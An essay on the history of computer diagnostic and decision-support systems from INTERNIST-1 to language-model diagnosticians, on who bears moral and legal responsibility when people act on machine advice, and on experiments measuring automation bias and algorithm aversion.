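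The program would have scored lower if its makers had included the 23 cases they left out. But it got seven diagnoses right that the hospital's doctors or the discussant had missed. A program that is less accurate than an expert can still be useful to her, as long as it makes different mistakes and she can tell which of its suggestions to take.

A doctor could have spotted many of INTERNIST-1's mistakes. Its most common mistake was to attribute a finding to the wrong cause. One patient had low potassium and a brain disturbance brought on by liver disease. The program attributed the low potassium to the brain disturbance, when low potassium helps to bring on the disturbance, so it never searched for what had lowered the potassium. It also couldn't reason about anatomy. In another case, where something was pressing on the stomach, it diagnosed liver cancer when the patient had an inflamed pancreas.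 It couldn't represent the order in which symptoms appeared either, which doctors use to tell appendicitis from a long-standing bowel disease. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for use on patients.

### The "Greek Oracle"

A consultation with INTERNIST-1 typically took 60 to 90 minutes. The doctor had to translate the case into the program's vocabulary, type it in and wait for a diagnosis. Miller and Masarie (1990) argued in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* that this ambitious design was part of the reason doctors had not taken up diagnostic programs. MYCIN's consultations had a similar form, although its user could ask for the rule behind each question.

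The developers disagreed about what to do next. Pople wanted a program that could reason about time, severity and causes. That would require a far more detailed knowledge base, and Myers, who had already spent ten years on the existing one, said he did not have another "person-century" of work left in him. Miller and Myers decided to keep the knowledge base as it was and change how doctors used it. As Miller later put it, few clinicians lose all their diagnostic abilities when they meet a difficult case; they usually need help with part of it.

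The result was Quick Medical Reference, or QMR, which ran on a personal computer and answered in seconds or minutes. A doctor could look up the most common findings in a rare disease, as in a textbook. She could enter a few findings and get a ranked list of diseases. For a fever, a certain heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count, QMR listed 135, starting with an infection of the heart valves. She could also propose a diagnosis herself, and QMR would show which findings supported it, which expected findings were missing and what to check next. She could still run a full consultation like INTERNIST-1's. The doctor therefore chose whether to use QMR as a reference work, a critic or a consultant.

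This changed what doctors could defer to. A list of 135 possibilities is closer to information than to a verdict, and the doctor has to do most of the choosing. But the case for the new design was largely about time and convenience, and didn't show that doctors who direct the search make better diagnoses than doctors who let the program lead. A doctor most needs help when she hasn't thought of the right disease, and she may miss it if she only checks the ones she already suspects.

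QMR's lists could help a physician who knew how to read them. In *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems*, Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994) tested QMR, DXplain and two other programs on 105 difficult cases that ten expert clinicians had prepared from real patients. No program was best on every measure. The programs listed the correct diagnosis in 52 to 71 per cent of cases, and most of their other suggestions were irrelevant. Yet each program suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts considered relevant but had not thought of themselves.

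According to the medical news site HCPLive, doctors needed up to six months to become skilled with QMR's more advanced functions. The company that sold QMR has stopped selling it, and Miller suspects that sales faltered because the company didn't train users properly. Miller (1994) reported in *Medical diagnostic decision-support systems* that simpler diagnostic programs had become common in medicine by 1994, but no single system was in widespread use.

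### Mazoué's proposal

In *Diagnosis Without Doctors* (1990), the philosopher James Mazoué argued for going in the opposite direction. He proposed "human-assisted computer diagnosis", in which people would examine the patient and a program would work out what was wrong. His argument went roughly like this:

1. Human diagnosis is prone to many kinds of error.
2. Collecting the data and making the diagnosis are independent tasks, so a person can do the first and a program the second.
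3. If programs diagnosed more reliably than doctors, it would be unethical to keep doctors in their traditional role.

Einhorn's biopsy study gives some support to the second step, because a formula made better use of the doctors' observations than the doctors did. Moor had already defended something like the third step.

But the third step depends on a condition, and in 1990 the evidence was against that condition being met. INTERNIST-1 had done worse than the expert discussants even on cases chosen to suit it. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987), a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, had reported that few programs, if any, were actively advising doctors.

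Even if a program beats an unaided doctor, a doctor who uses the program might beat both, so the first result alone does not justify removing the doctor from the diagnosis. Miller wanted to judge progress by whether clinicians do better with a program than without it. That test does not compare the doctor using the program with the program alone, which is the comparison that matters most to Mazoué. Later trials of doctors assisted by AI have made both comparisons.

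### The Standard View

Miller replied to Mazoué the same year, defending what both men called the Standard View, that diagnostic programs may help doctors but cannot replace them. Goodman and Cushman (2014) later set out the view at length in a chapter they wrote with Miller. They hold that even an excellent program should remain subservient to clinical judgement, and that for the time being hospitals should use diagnostic programs only where a knowledgeable clinician can immediately override bad advice.

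Miller's central claim was that diagnosis is a process and not an event. It starts with what he called "eliciting a portion of the patient's life story", including what the patient was like before the illness and how he understands it. The doctor then chooses further questions and tests, perhaps over weeks. Sometimes she tries a treatment and learns what the disease is from the patient's response. Naming the disease from a finished list of findings is only a small part of the process.

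This is a good objection to Mazoué's second step. What a doctor looks for depends on what she already suspects, so she can't hand over complete data before the diagnosis has begun. But this doesn't show that a person must make the diagnosis. INTERNIST-1 also chose its questions according to which diseases ranked highest at the time. If gathering data and interpreting it belong together, a program that is good at both might do both, with people carrying out the examinations it requests.

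Several of Miller's other reasons were about the programs of the day. INTERNIST-1 couldn't follow the course of an illness, it covered only some diseases, and a doctor had to spend a long time entering a description of the patient. He was right about these limits, and right that the programs available in 1990 couldn't safely replace doctors. However, these are reasons to wait for better programs. Goodman and Cushman accept this, since they say that humans might not always be better at these tasks and that researchers must keep testing whether they are.

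Miller also thought that diagnosis requires a broad knowledge of people, which could mean that a program without such knowledge will get diagnoses wrong. *The Role of Empathy in Critical Reasoning* argues similarly that current medical AI has no first-hand experience of human interests and is therefore limited in the reasoning that diagnosis needs. If so, it should make errors in certain cases, for example when a frightened patient plays down his drinking. A program that made no more of these errors than doctors do would be strong evidence against the argument.

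Or Miller could mean that a patient needs more than a correct diagnosis. Someone has to tell him he has cancer, explain what that means and offer comfort. Someone also has to decide with him whether another test is worth the discomfort and expense, which is judgement in the sense of weighing values. These tasks would remain however accurate the program became. But Mazoué could accept all of this and still say that the program should make the diagnosis, because a doctor can comfort a patient she did not diagnose.

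A further reason was that states license clinicians, not programs, to practise medicine. The philosopher Stephen John (2022) suggests that a diagnosis is something like a judge's verdict. When a judge finds a defendant guilty, she makes him liable to punishment as well as stating a fact about him. A diagnosis can similarly entitle a patient to sick pay or a prescription. On this account, an accurate program with no authority would be predicting a diagnosis very well rather than making one. That is Moor's distinction between the ability to make decisions and the power to make them. The distinction doesn't settle whether a legislature should grant that power, as Utah has begun to do for repeat prescriptions.

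### A system that orders its own tests

In 2025 Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft took 304 cases from the published series that Miller's team had used. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, they turned these into an exercise much closer to Miller's description of diagnosis. The diagnostician saw only a short summary at first, such as the patient's age and main complaint. A language model held the rest of the file and released a finding only when the diagnostician asked the right question or ordered the right test, and each test had a price.

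The researchers' system, MAI-DxO, had a language model play a panel of doctors with different jobs. One kept a ranked list of diseases, another chose tests, another looked for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and another tracked the cost. Running on OpenAI's o3 model, the system reached the correct diagnosis in about 80 per cent of cases, with no doctor reading the case or checking its answer. Twenty-one practising doctors from the United States and Britain averaged 20 per cent on 56 of the cases. The system spent about $2,400 a case on tests and visits, compared with nearly $3,000 for the doctors.

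The doctors' score is a poor guide to how they would do at work. They were generalists facing cases that would normally go to specialists, and the researchers did not let them consult books, search engines or colleagues. But these disadvantages did not affect the system's own score of 80 per cent, and language models have improved a good deal since. Miller's objections to the programs of 1990 mostly no longer apply. A language model can read a case history in ordinary prose, including the order in which symptoms appeared, and can choose the next test based on the result of the last one.

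Choosing tests economically turned out to be a separate skill from diagnosing accurately. Without the panel, o3 was almost as accurate but spent about $7,850 a case. A count of correct diagnoses would hardly have distinguished the two setups, although the difference in cost would have mattered to a patient.

We can learn much less from the experiment about an ordinary clinic, because every patient studied had a serious and puzzling disease. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 clinic patients have such a disease. A system that identifies 8 of them, but also wrongly suspects one in 5 per cent of the other 990, will raise about 50 false alarms. Some of those patients will have unnecessary biopsies. Doctors spend much of their time deciding when to leave a patient alone, and the cases in the experiment couldn't test that judgement.

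The system also did not have to deal with a patient. Google's AMIE, a language model built for medical conversations, did question people in a trial that Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues published in 2025. Actors playing patients in 159 scenarios consulted AMIE and primary care doctors by text chat, without knowing which was which, and AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. Doctors are not used to taking a history by typing, and the actors had no real illness to fear. Still, the result counts against the idea that only a person can draw out the information needed for a diagnosis.

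In both studies, people supplied much of what the machine relied on. Clinicians had examined the Massachusetts patients, read their scans and written up the results, as Collins would have pointed out. This arrangement is close to the human-assisted computer diagnosis that Mazoué proposed, except that the program also decides which data people should collect.

The Standard View relies on the doctor to recognise the program's mistakes. That was reasonable to expect with INTERNIST-1, which mistook an inflamed pancreas for liver cancer. Recognising mistakes is much harder with a system that solves most of the cases she would get wrong, because her disagreement is weak evidence that the system is mistaken. A hospital could let such a system's diagnosis stand and still have her explain it to the patient, discuss with him how much more testing he wants, and sign the record. She would then be signing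 a diagnosis that she did not make and perhaps could not have made.

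## Who answers for a decision based on machine advice, from 1985

A doctor who signs a diagnosis she could not have made herself is relying on something she can't check. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig argued that relying on others in this way is often the only reasonable thing to do. Other philosophers later used his argument to ask who is to blame when somebody follows a computer's advice and a person dies.

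### Believing what one can't check

Hardwig (1985) began *Epistemic Dependence* by listing things he believed without the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car's carburettor needed rebuilding. He could imagine getting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

Suppose A has evidence for a claim and B has none. Hardwig argued that if B has good reason to believe that A has good reason to believe the claim, then B has good reason to believe it too. In this relation, called epistemic dependence, B's reason is that A has done the work needed to find out whether the claim is true, and it has no direct bearing on the claim itself.

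B may be unable to do that work himself or even to understand A's evidence. Hardwig had struggled with first-year calculus and thought he might never follow the case for relativity, but he still considered his belief in it rational. If it weren't, most of what anyone believes in a modern society would be irrational too, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

Hardwig concluded that a layperson cannot rationally refuse to defer to someone she accepts as an expert. She can raise objections, but only the expert can tell whether they are any good. He allowed exceptions when she has reason to think the expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. When the best experts disagree, she should suspend belief if she can. She can also ask other experts about the first one, though she then depends on them as well.

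A doctor using a diagnostic program isn't a layperson, so Hardwig's conclusion applies less strictly to her. But he thought experts depend on one another too. His example was a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number. A doctor can similarly know more about her patient than any program contains and still depend on the program for the probability of a rare disease.

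This argument supports the doctor who believes a diagnosis she can't check, but it doesn't settle whether she should answer for the patient's death if the diagnosis is wrong.

### How a consultant becomes the decider

In 1992 Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn, who studied the ethics of computer design, discussed a program called APACHE. It measured how ill adults in intensive care were and predicted outcomes such as their risk of dying and length of stay, according to InformationWeek's *Can Critical Care Analytics Overcome Ethics Concerns?*, written by a former employee of the company that sold the program. A hospital could use those predictions when deciding whether to withdraw life support.

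Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, draws on Friedman and Kahn's account. APACHE's designers recommended it only for consultation and said it should not be a "closed loop" system, in which the computer's output takes effect without a person deciding. But it could become one in practice. If its predictions keep proving accurate, overworked staff may start to follow them routinely, and a doctor who disagrees may find it hard to challenge a tool that everyone else trusts. Once nobody challenges it, its predictions determine the decision, even though a doctor still signs the form.

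The rules of Utah's scheme show when its prescription chatbot stops needing a doctor's approval, but on a ward that uses a program like APACHE, the doctor may stop playing a part in the decision even though the rules stay the same.

The program's record can also become misleading. If staff withdraw life support from patients the program predicts will die, those patients will die, and its predictions will appear correct. Nobody will find out whether some of them would have lived with further treatment.

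A prediction of death also doesn't settle how small a chance of survival is worth weeks of painful treatment. That depends on what the patient would want. A hospital that withdraws treatment whenever the predicted risk of death passes 95 per cent makes that decision for every patient, perhaps without anyone intending to.

Cummings worried that such programs act as a "moral buffer" between people and their actions, because a doctor can tell herself that the computer turned off the ventilator. As evidence, she cited interviews with 29 male computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for errors. The sample is small and unusual, though these students should have been less likely than most people to be confused about computers. The interviews also can't establish who deserves the blame, since they only record whom people blame.

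### Van den Hoven's argument

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, most accounts hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had some control over it, could have known what her action might lead to, and was free to act differently. The Dutch philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven argued in 1998 that some people who work with computers do not meet these conditions.

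Van den Hoven writes in *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development* that computers let people reason and decide in ways they couldn't alone, but may also stop them from thinking for themselves about what is right and from answering to others for what they did.

Rooksby (2009), in *How to be a responsible slave*, sets out his argument in detail before criticising it. Van den Hoven was concerned with a kind of workplace that he called an "epistemic niche", which meets four conditions:

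- **Inscrutability:** nobody can keep track of everything the computers are doing.
- **Pressure:** the user has to decide, has very little time, and can't get help from outside.
- **Error:** the system may contain programming mistakes, false assumptions about the world, or faults that appear only when it is connected to other systems. Testing can't rule all of these out.
- **Opacity:** the user therefore can't question the system as she would question a human expert to find out whether to trust it.

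The rest of the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The user has good reason to think that the system is right but can't check its claims, so she is epistemically dependent on it.
2. Someone who depends on a system in this way, and works in a niche that the system is part of, is "epistemically enslaved" to it.
3. People can't choose their beliefs at will, and her training has taught her to treat the system's picture of the world as accurate. She is therefore compelled to believe what it tells her.
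4. Because she doesn't know the grounds for her belief, she can't really decide for herself what to do or fully justify it to anyone else.
5. A person who can't do these things lacks moral autonomy, so she isn't morally responsible for a disaster that results from the system's error.

The pressure condition is easiest to see in war. Cummings describes how operators of the American Patriot missile system in Iraq had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The displays were confusing and often wrong, and the operators lacked training. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. It would be harsh to blame an operator for failing to investigate in ten seconds.

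### Was the user really compelled?

Rooksby first objected that this sort of "enslavement" is extremely common. A driver can't check her mechanic's work, and the mechanic may have made a mistake she can't discover. Only one of van den Hoven's four conditions, pressure, goes beyond ordinary dependence on an expert. If dependence and pressure together removed responsibility, people would be responsible for far less than we normally think.

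The objection shows that van den Hoven's term covers too much, but he could reply that pressure is the decisive difference between the two cases. The Patriot operator had no chance to get a second opinion, whereas the driver could have asked another mechanic the week before.

Her second, more damaging objection is that even if people can't choose their beliefs, it doesn't follow that a machine can force a belief on them. Drivers usually trust the petrol gauge, but they can doubt it. Rooksby used a distinction that the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen drew in 1992. In Cohen's sense, to believe something is to feel that it is true. Accepting it means deciding to use it as a premise when working out what to think or do, which a person can do without believing it.

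Her example is an air traffic controller who sees a plane heading towards a runway and believes the runway isn't clear. The computer indicates that it is. She knows the computer is generally much more reliable than she is, so she accepts its report and acts on it, while still believing it is wrong. If the planes collide, she can't say that the computer forced her to believe anything, so her defence would have to be that it was rational to defer.

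That is a different sort of defence, because other people can examine it. They can ask how reliable the system was, what the controller could see, and how much harm waiting would have done. In this example, the defence looks weak. Suppose she trusts the computer so much that she puts the chance of another plane on the runway at 1 in 1,000. A collision is far more than 1,000 times as bad as making a plane circle once more, so she should tell the pilot to go round, even if she is right to accept that the runway is probably clear. The defence would be much stronger if sending the plane round were also dangerous, say because it was almost out of fuel.

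A similar conflict arose in a real disaster in 1988, when the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship with an advanced system for tracking aircraft, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Two nearby American warships had correctly identified the plane as civilian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that their captains did not dispute the *Vincennes*'s identification, because they assumed that its system gave its crew information they lacked. The captains had good general reasons to assume this, but they could easily have reported what they had found without deciding which ship was right.

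The system's data were correct, and Cummings reports that investigators found nothing wrong with its software or hardware, but the display didn't show how fast the airliner's altitude was changing. The crew had to work this out by comparing readings, and thought the plane was descending towards them when it was climbing. People who say they trusted the computer may have trusted their own interpretation of the data it displayed.

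### The French police

Rooksby's remaining objection is that users often have a choice about what to do even when they have no choice about what to believe. French police officers once shot and killed the driver of a car that their computer wrongly listed as stolen. Even if they couldn't have known about the mistake, the computer had only listed the car as stolen. It hadn't recommended shooting, and Rooksby assumes that they had less deadly options.

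She tests their excuse against the philosopher Ronald Milo's rule that ignorance excuses people only if they couldn't have avoided the act, given what they didn't know, and couldn't reasonably have been expected to know better. The officers could have avoided shooting, so they have to answer for it.

Even if the computer had been right that the car was stolen, the theft alone could hardly have justified killing the driver. The false record explains why the officers approached the car, but it does little to excuse what they did next.

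This defence of responsibility works best for knowledge provision, where the system supplies a fact and leaves the user to decide what follows. It works less well when a system recommends a specific act and the user has only a few seconds to decide. Rooksby accepted that a person who takes orders from a system may have no reasonable alternative, and that some users should escape blame. She objected that the term "epistemic enslavement" doesn't identify which users those are.

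### Duties before the emergency

Van den Hoven didn't want to leave disasters with nobody to answer for them, so he gave users a duty that applies before anything goes wrong. A controller's task is to land planes, and she must do it without causing harm. He added a "meta-task responsibility" to ensure that conditions allow her to do both. If she has known for months that the display freezes in heavy traffic and has told nobody, she can't fully excuse herself by saying she had no time to check it on the night of the crash.

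Rooksby thought this was roughly right for someone working alone. A man who has promised to feed a dog, and plans to take the bus to buy its meat, should make sure there is a bus. But a junior employee can't make sure a large computer system is free of errors, since even its designers can't guarantee that. She also can't always tell whether a false entry came from the program or from her manager. If every user had to ensure the whole system was sound, the most junior staff would have to check up on their managers.

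Her alternative was to give the duty to the organisation, which should then assign parts of it to particular people and give them the time and training to carry them out. Staff are rarely under pressure all day, so they can use quieter hours to discuss odd results. They also need a safe way to report problems, such as an anonymous complaints service.

In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation machine for cancer patients, gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, poor testing, overconfidence and inadequate investigation of earlier accidents among the causes. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages that she had learned to ignore them. Many people could have acted differently, but no single failure would have been enough to cause the deaths, so it is hard to say who should answer for them.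 Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. An organisation can reduce it by making one person responsible for finding out why the machine keeps producing error messages.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, similarly argue that responsibility need not disappear when public agencies adopt AI. When it does, they blame people's choices in designing the technology and the institution. On this view, managers who gave an operator only ten seconds to veto a missile launch can't use the lack of time as an excuse, because they created it.

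Some of the confusion comes from the word "responsible", which has several meanings. A faulty valve can be responsible for a flood because it caused the flood. A night nurse is responsible for a ward because looking after it is her job, and an employer may be responsible for paying compensation even though she did nothing wrong. In *Computers in control* (1999), Kuflik distinguished six senses of the word and asked which of them could apply to a computer. A program can be responsible for a wrong prescription in the sense of having caused it, but it doesn't follow that anyone can reasonably demand an apology from it.

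Kuflik agreed that a person can reasonably defer to greater expertise, whether it belongs to a human or a computer. But she can't reasonably give up "background-oversight" responsibility. She must be ready to review periodically whether the expert is still doing what she authorised it to do, and to withdraw that authority if it isn't. Such a review would have shown by 1983 that MYCIN's rules were out of date. A hospital committee that met once a year should have noticed this, even if a doctor consulting the system at night might not have.

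Oversight of this kind also avoids some of the damage that frequent overrides can do. Someone who examines a program's last 1,000 recommendations can find out whether it has become unreliable without guessing, case by case, which ones are wrong.

The philosopher Babushkina has recently argued that users must evaluate the reasons for acting on a system's output when they make a decision. In her example, someone is deciding whether to adopt an animal he can't see, and a program with a high success rate classifies it as probably a dog. The program recognises wolves by the snow in the background, because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow, so it might mistake a wolf photographed on grass for a dog.

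Babushkina thinks that the user remains responsible, because relying on AI doesn't coerce him and he can get relevant information. This is reasonable if he has a week to decide, since he can ask what kinds of photographs the program was tested on without understanding how it works. If he has only ten seconds, someone else would need to have asked beforehand.

Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025), in *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*, revise the older argument, which rested on compelled belief, to apply to machine learning systems in hospitals. They worry instead that a doctor who can't assess a recommendation on the spot is morally obliged to comply, because she couldn't justify the risk of going against it at the time. They look for a remedy in workplace design.

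This avoids Rooksby's objection about belief, since a doctor can be obliged to act on advice that she doubts. But the obligation depends on what is at stake. A doctor who gives antibiotics against a program's advice, because missing meningitis would be much worse than treating a patient needlessly, can justify her decision without showing that the program is wrong. The argument for obligation is more convincing when both mistakes are grave, as with a dangerous operation that the patient may or may not need.

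### Loomis and the secret score

Courts have had to decide similar questions about judges. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Wisconsin Supreme Court, 2016), prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to trying to flee an officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. A report prepared for the sentencing judge included results from COMPAS, a commercial program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from one to ten by comparing him with a group of similar people. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales.

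The report included a warning against using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how harsh a sentence should be. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk scores. The sentences added up to six years in confinement and five under supervision.

Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores because the company kept its method secret. He also argued that he was entitled to a sentence based on him as an individual, and objected that the program took gender into account. An expert witness testified that the court didn't know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

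The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider the scores within certain limits, and that the scores had not been "determinative" because the judge had given independent reasons for the sentence. The judge had also said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. According to *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, in Today's General Counsel, future reports would have to warn judges that the method was secret, that nobody had validated it in Wisconsin, and that some studies questioned whether it disproportionately rated black offenders as high-risk. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the ruling in place.

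The sentencing judge met most of van den Hoven's conditions, but he wasn't under the same pressure. He could have postponed the hearing, called an expert or ignored the scores. So even on van den Hoven's account, he remained answerable for the sentence. The opacity was also unnecessary, since it came from a company's decision to protect its product.

It is harder to say how a score can be one factor without being determinative. If a judge would always give the same sentence without the score, there is little point in showing it to him. If the score sometimes makes the difference between probation and prison, it determines the outcome in those cases, even though the judge has other reasons too. The court could answer that a score may still help to set the conditions of supervision, which was closer to what COMPAS was designed for. But that would be a reason to keep it out of the decision about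 prison.

The test also relies on the judge's account of what he would have done. He may be sincere and still not know how much a high score affected how he read the rest of the file. In Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the law professor Christopher Slobogin predicted that, other things being equal, a high score would make a minimum sentence much less likely, whatever warnings came with it.

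### SCHUFA and the lender

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), the European Union's highest court looked at how people used a score across many cases. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor report on her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind the report. It told her the score and described its method in general terms, but refused to reveal which facts it had used and how it had weighted them. SCHUFA said it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

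Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If the lender alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its score. The lender didn't have the information to explain it, so the German court that referred the case saw that the woman would be unable to get an explanation from either company.

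The CJEU held that producing the score is an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, explains that the judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved. A score's legal status therefore depends partly on how others use it. SCHUFA is an adviser if a bank treats the score as minor background information, but a decider if the bank nearly always follows it. Friedman and Kahn had feared that machine advice in intensive care would turn into decisions in the same way.

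What lenders usually do seems a better test than what one of them says he would have done. But a lender that often agrees with a score isn't necessarily deferring to it. A bank that rejects 98 of every 100 applicants with poor scores may be following the scores, or its staff may have looked at the applicants' debts and reached the same conclusions. To find out which, an investigator would need cases in which the staff assessed the applicant before seeing the score and disagreed with it. If the bank followed the score in nearly all of those cases, its staff had little influence on its decisions.

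The ruling didn't ban credit scoring. Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, as long as there are safeguards. The law firm Heuking noted in *ECJ rules on Schufa scoring* (2023) that the German court still had to examine whether national law provided a suitable exception. In February 2025, in a case about another credit agency, the same European court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision system used their data. A company that claims trade secrecy has to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's.

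### Rules for the person who reviews the advice

American regulation of medical software depends partly on whether a doctor can check the advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a program that advises health professionals can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. For example, it must not analyse medical images, and it must let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when diagnosing or treating a patient.

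In Hardwig's terms, the exemption covers programs on which the doctor isn't epistemically dependent. MYCIN could display its rules, which would have helped it qualify, at least with doctors who could judge them. A language model might qualify by giving reasons and references that a doctor can check.

A program that fails the condition can still be legal, but it may have to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that regulates medical devices. The law thus lets doctors use some systems they can't check, provided that somebody with more time and expertise has checked them first. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on the exemption. It had previously treated software that gave a single specific recommendation as a device. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions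 are met.

A single recommendation is quicker to read than a list, but also quicker to accept without thinking. A doctor who sees ceftriaxone, cefotaxime and a third drug has to choose among them. If she sees only ceftriaxone, she can still review the basis for it, but she doesn't have to.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, deals more directly with the reviewer. It requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and programs that assess people's creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight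 to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most of these duties, and August 2027 for systems that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the first date by up to 16 months and the second by up to 12.

Article 14 wouldn't help the Patriot operator, because the Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. It could help a civilian who had equally confusing displays and as little time to object, if the system counted as high-risk. It would do less for a doctor whose program is right more often than she is. She would have the authority to override the program, the training to understand its output and a warning about relying on it too much. Article 14 contains no warning about relying on it too little, although a doctor who rejects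 good advice can harm a patient just as badly. A warning about automation bias also protects patients only if it makes people behave differently, which experiments can test.

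## How people respond to machine advice, in experiments from 1999

Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong machine advice, or to overlook problems the machine fails to detect. Psychologists began to measure it in the 1990s, when cockpit computers had taken over much of the flying and pilots supervised them. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who monitored a simulated flight with a computer's help to people who did so without it. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail.

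Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They had to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick and press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed certain points on a map. Half of them had a computerised aid that announced these events and which button to press. The experimenters told these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and map never did.

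Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. On average, students with the aid missed 2.4 of the six events it didn't announce, while students without it missed 0.2 of the same six. The aided students also obeyed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or map contradicted every one. Nearly a quarter obeyed all six, and only one student obeyed none.

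Participants underrated the aid, estimating that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94 per cent. Yet they relied on it more than their own estimate justified, perhaps because using the joystick kept them busy and checking took effort.

A student who obeys a wrong instruction could have overridden it. The right to override doesn't help when the aid misses an event and the student never looks at the gauge, because she has no view of her own to weigh against the lack of an alert.

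Even so, the aid did more good than harm if every event counts equally. On the 88 events it handled properly, students with the aid gave 83.0 correct responses and those without it gave 71.9. Over all 100 events, the totals were 88.7 and 83.7. The 1999 article says that the unaided students did better, which is true of the events the aid got wrong but not of these totals. The aid led to about 11 more correct responses where it was right and about six fewer where it was wrong. It would therefore have done more harm than good if mistakes on the events it got wrong were more than about twice as serious as mistakes on the others.

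In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits, and who may behave differently from students taking part for course credit. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not they had been made so, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, though careful pilots may simply be more inclined to say they feel accountable. Pilots also tended to remember absent cues that they would have expected to see. A doctor who has to justify following a program could likewise sincerely describe a check that she never made.

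### Aversion and appreciation

Other experiments found that people relied on machines too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to predict how well real business students had done compared with their classmates, using facts such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Some participants first saw how the model did on 15 students, some made 15 predictions of their own, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether to rely on the model or on themselves for 10 more students, earning a dollar for each prediction that was close enough.

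The model's predictions correlated much more strongly with the real results (0.53) than the participants' predictions did (0.16). But people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion.

The participants' ratings suggest that their mistake was barely lowering their confidence in themselves after seeing their own errors. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had seen no predictions rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 and in themselves at 2.70. People who had seen both perform gave ratings of 2.63 and 2.66. It was reasonable to think less of the model, which the experimenters had called sophisticated and which had missed by 23 percentiles on average, but the participants' own predictions had missed by 27.

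Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looks like the opposite. They had 202 people guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them advice and let them guess again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound off the truth, but half the participants read that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. The researchers then calculated how far each person had moved towards the advice:

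weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, receives advice of 163 and changes the guess to 152 has moved 45 per cent of the way to the advice. People moved that far on average when they thought the advice came from an algorithm, and 30 per cent of the way when they thought it came from other people. Labelling the advice as an algorithm's had a similar effect on forecasts of which songs would be popular, and on guesses about whether one stranger would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result about attraction, and the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

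The two sets of findings are compatible. Logg's participants hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes, and in Dietvorst's experiments people who hadn't seen the model perform did not avoid it either. People also trust their own judgement more than a stranger's. In another of Logg's experiments, 88 per cent chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66 per cent chose it over their own.

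People can show "appreciation" for an algorithm and still give its advice too little weight. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that the algorithm's advice drew on 314 other people's estimates. Such advice should count for far more than one person's guess, but participants moved their own estimates only 34 per cent of the way towards it.

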